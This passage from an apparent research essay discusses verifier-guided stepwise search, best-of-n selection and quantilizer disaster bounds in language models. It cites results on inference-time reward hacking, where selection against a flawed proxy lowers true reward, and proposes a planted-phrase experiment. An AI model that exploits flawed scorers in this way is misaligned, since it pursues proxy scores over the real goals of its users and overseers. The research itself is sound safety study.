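Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* that stepwise selection helps at first and then falls behind. Their search kept one or more partial solutions at each step and drew eight continuations for each. With one partial solution, this is best-of-eight at every step. On a set of school mathematics problems, the success rate of searches guided by a process reward model was over 20 percentage points higher than that of a single ordinary attempt. Part of that lead comes from extra computation, since the ordinary attempt drew only one candidate per step.

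With 32 solutions instead of one, ordinary sampling led by about 5 points on the same problems. On the hardest problems in a competition set, it led by 24 or 38 points, depending on the type of scorer. These figures count a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct, so they favour methods that produce varied attempts and don't measure the accuracy of a single chosen answer.

Yu and colleagues traced between 77% and 89% of failed searches to steps where the scorer discarded every path that could still have led to a correct answer. Giving the scorer more candidates often helped little and sometimes made its selection worse. A larger set may contain more bad paths with inflated scores, which would explain this result. Repeated small selections can then fill the surviving set with variations on the same mistake.

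*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports experiments in which best-of-n chose among complete answers using deliberately misleading scores. True reward eventually fell as n grew, even when the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses. A designer can therefore set a cutoff that is too strict for the scorer's accuracy even when selecting whole answers.

### What a direct test would need

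These experiments support the prediction that step-level limits can miss harm that accumulates, and they show that stepwise selection can depend heavily on scores for unfinished plans. They can't confirm the 1/q bound, because average accuracy is weak evidence about rare disasters, and a method can have an enormous worst-case multiplier even if the tests never include the kind of cost that would reveal it.

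Testing the bound by waiting for disasters would take many runs. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in 10,000 runs, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause up to one in 1,000. Observers would need about 3,000 runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. They would also need to know the base rate, and would learn nothing about other kinds of disaster.

Researchers can run an easier test on a language model, because they can plant a harmless pattern and count how often it appears. Suppose an answer has ten blocks, the model independently has an even chance of using a certain phrase in each block, and the scorer rewards only uses of that phrase. The model would use the phrase in all ten blocks in about one answer in 1,000. Choosing the best of ten complete answers would produce this full pattern about 1% of the time. Choosing the best of ten options for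 each block would produce it about 99% of the time, although both methods generate the same amount of text.

This follows from arithmetic, but an experiment could show whether the errors of real scorers build up in the same way, and whether weaker blockwise cuts prevent this without losing most of the benefit. It would not show whether agents abandon their plans or pay to change them. Testing that would require an agent that can recalculate partway through a task, ideally with someone offering it trades, and none of the experiments above includes such an agent.
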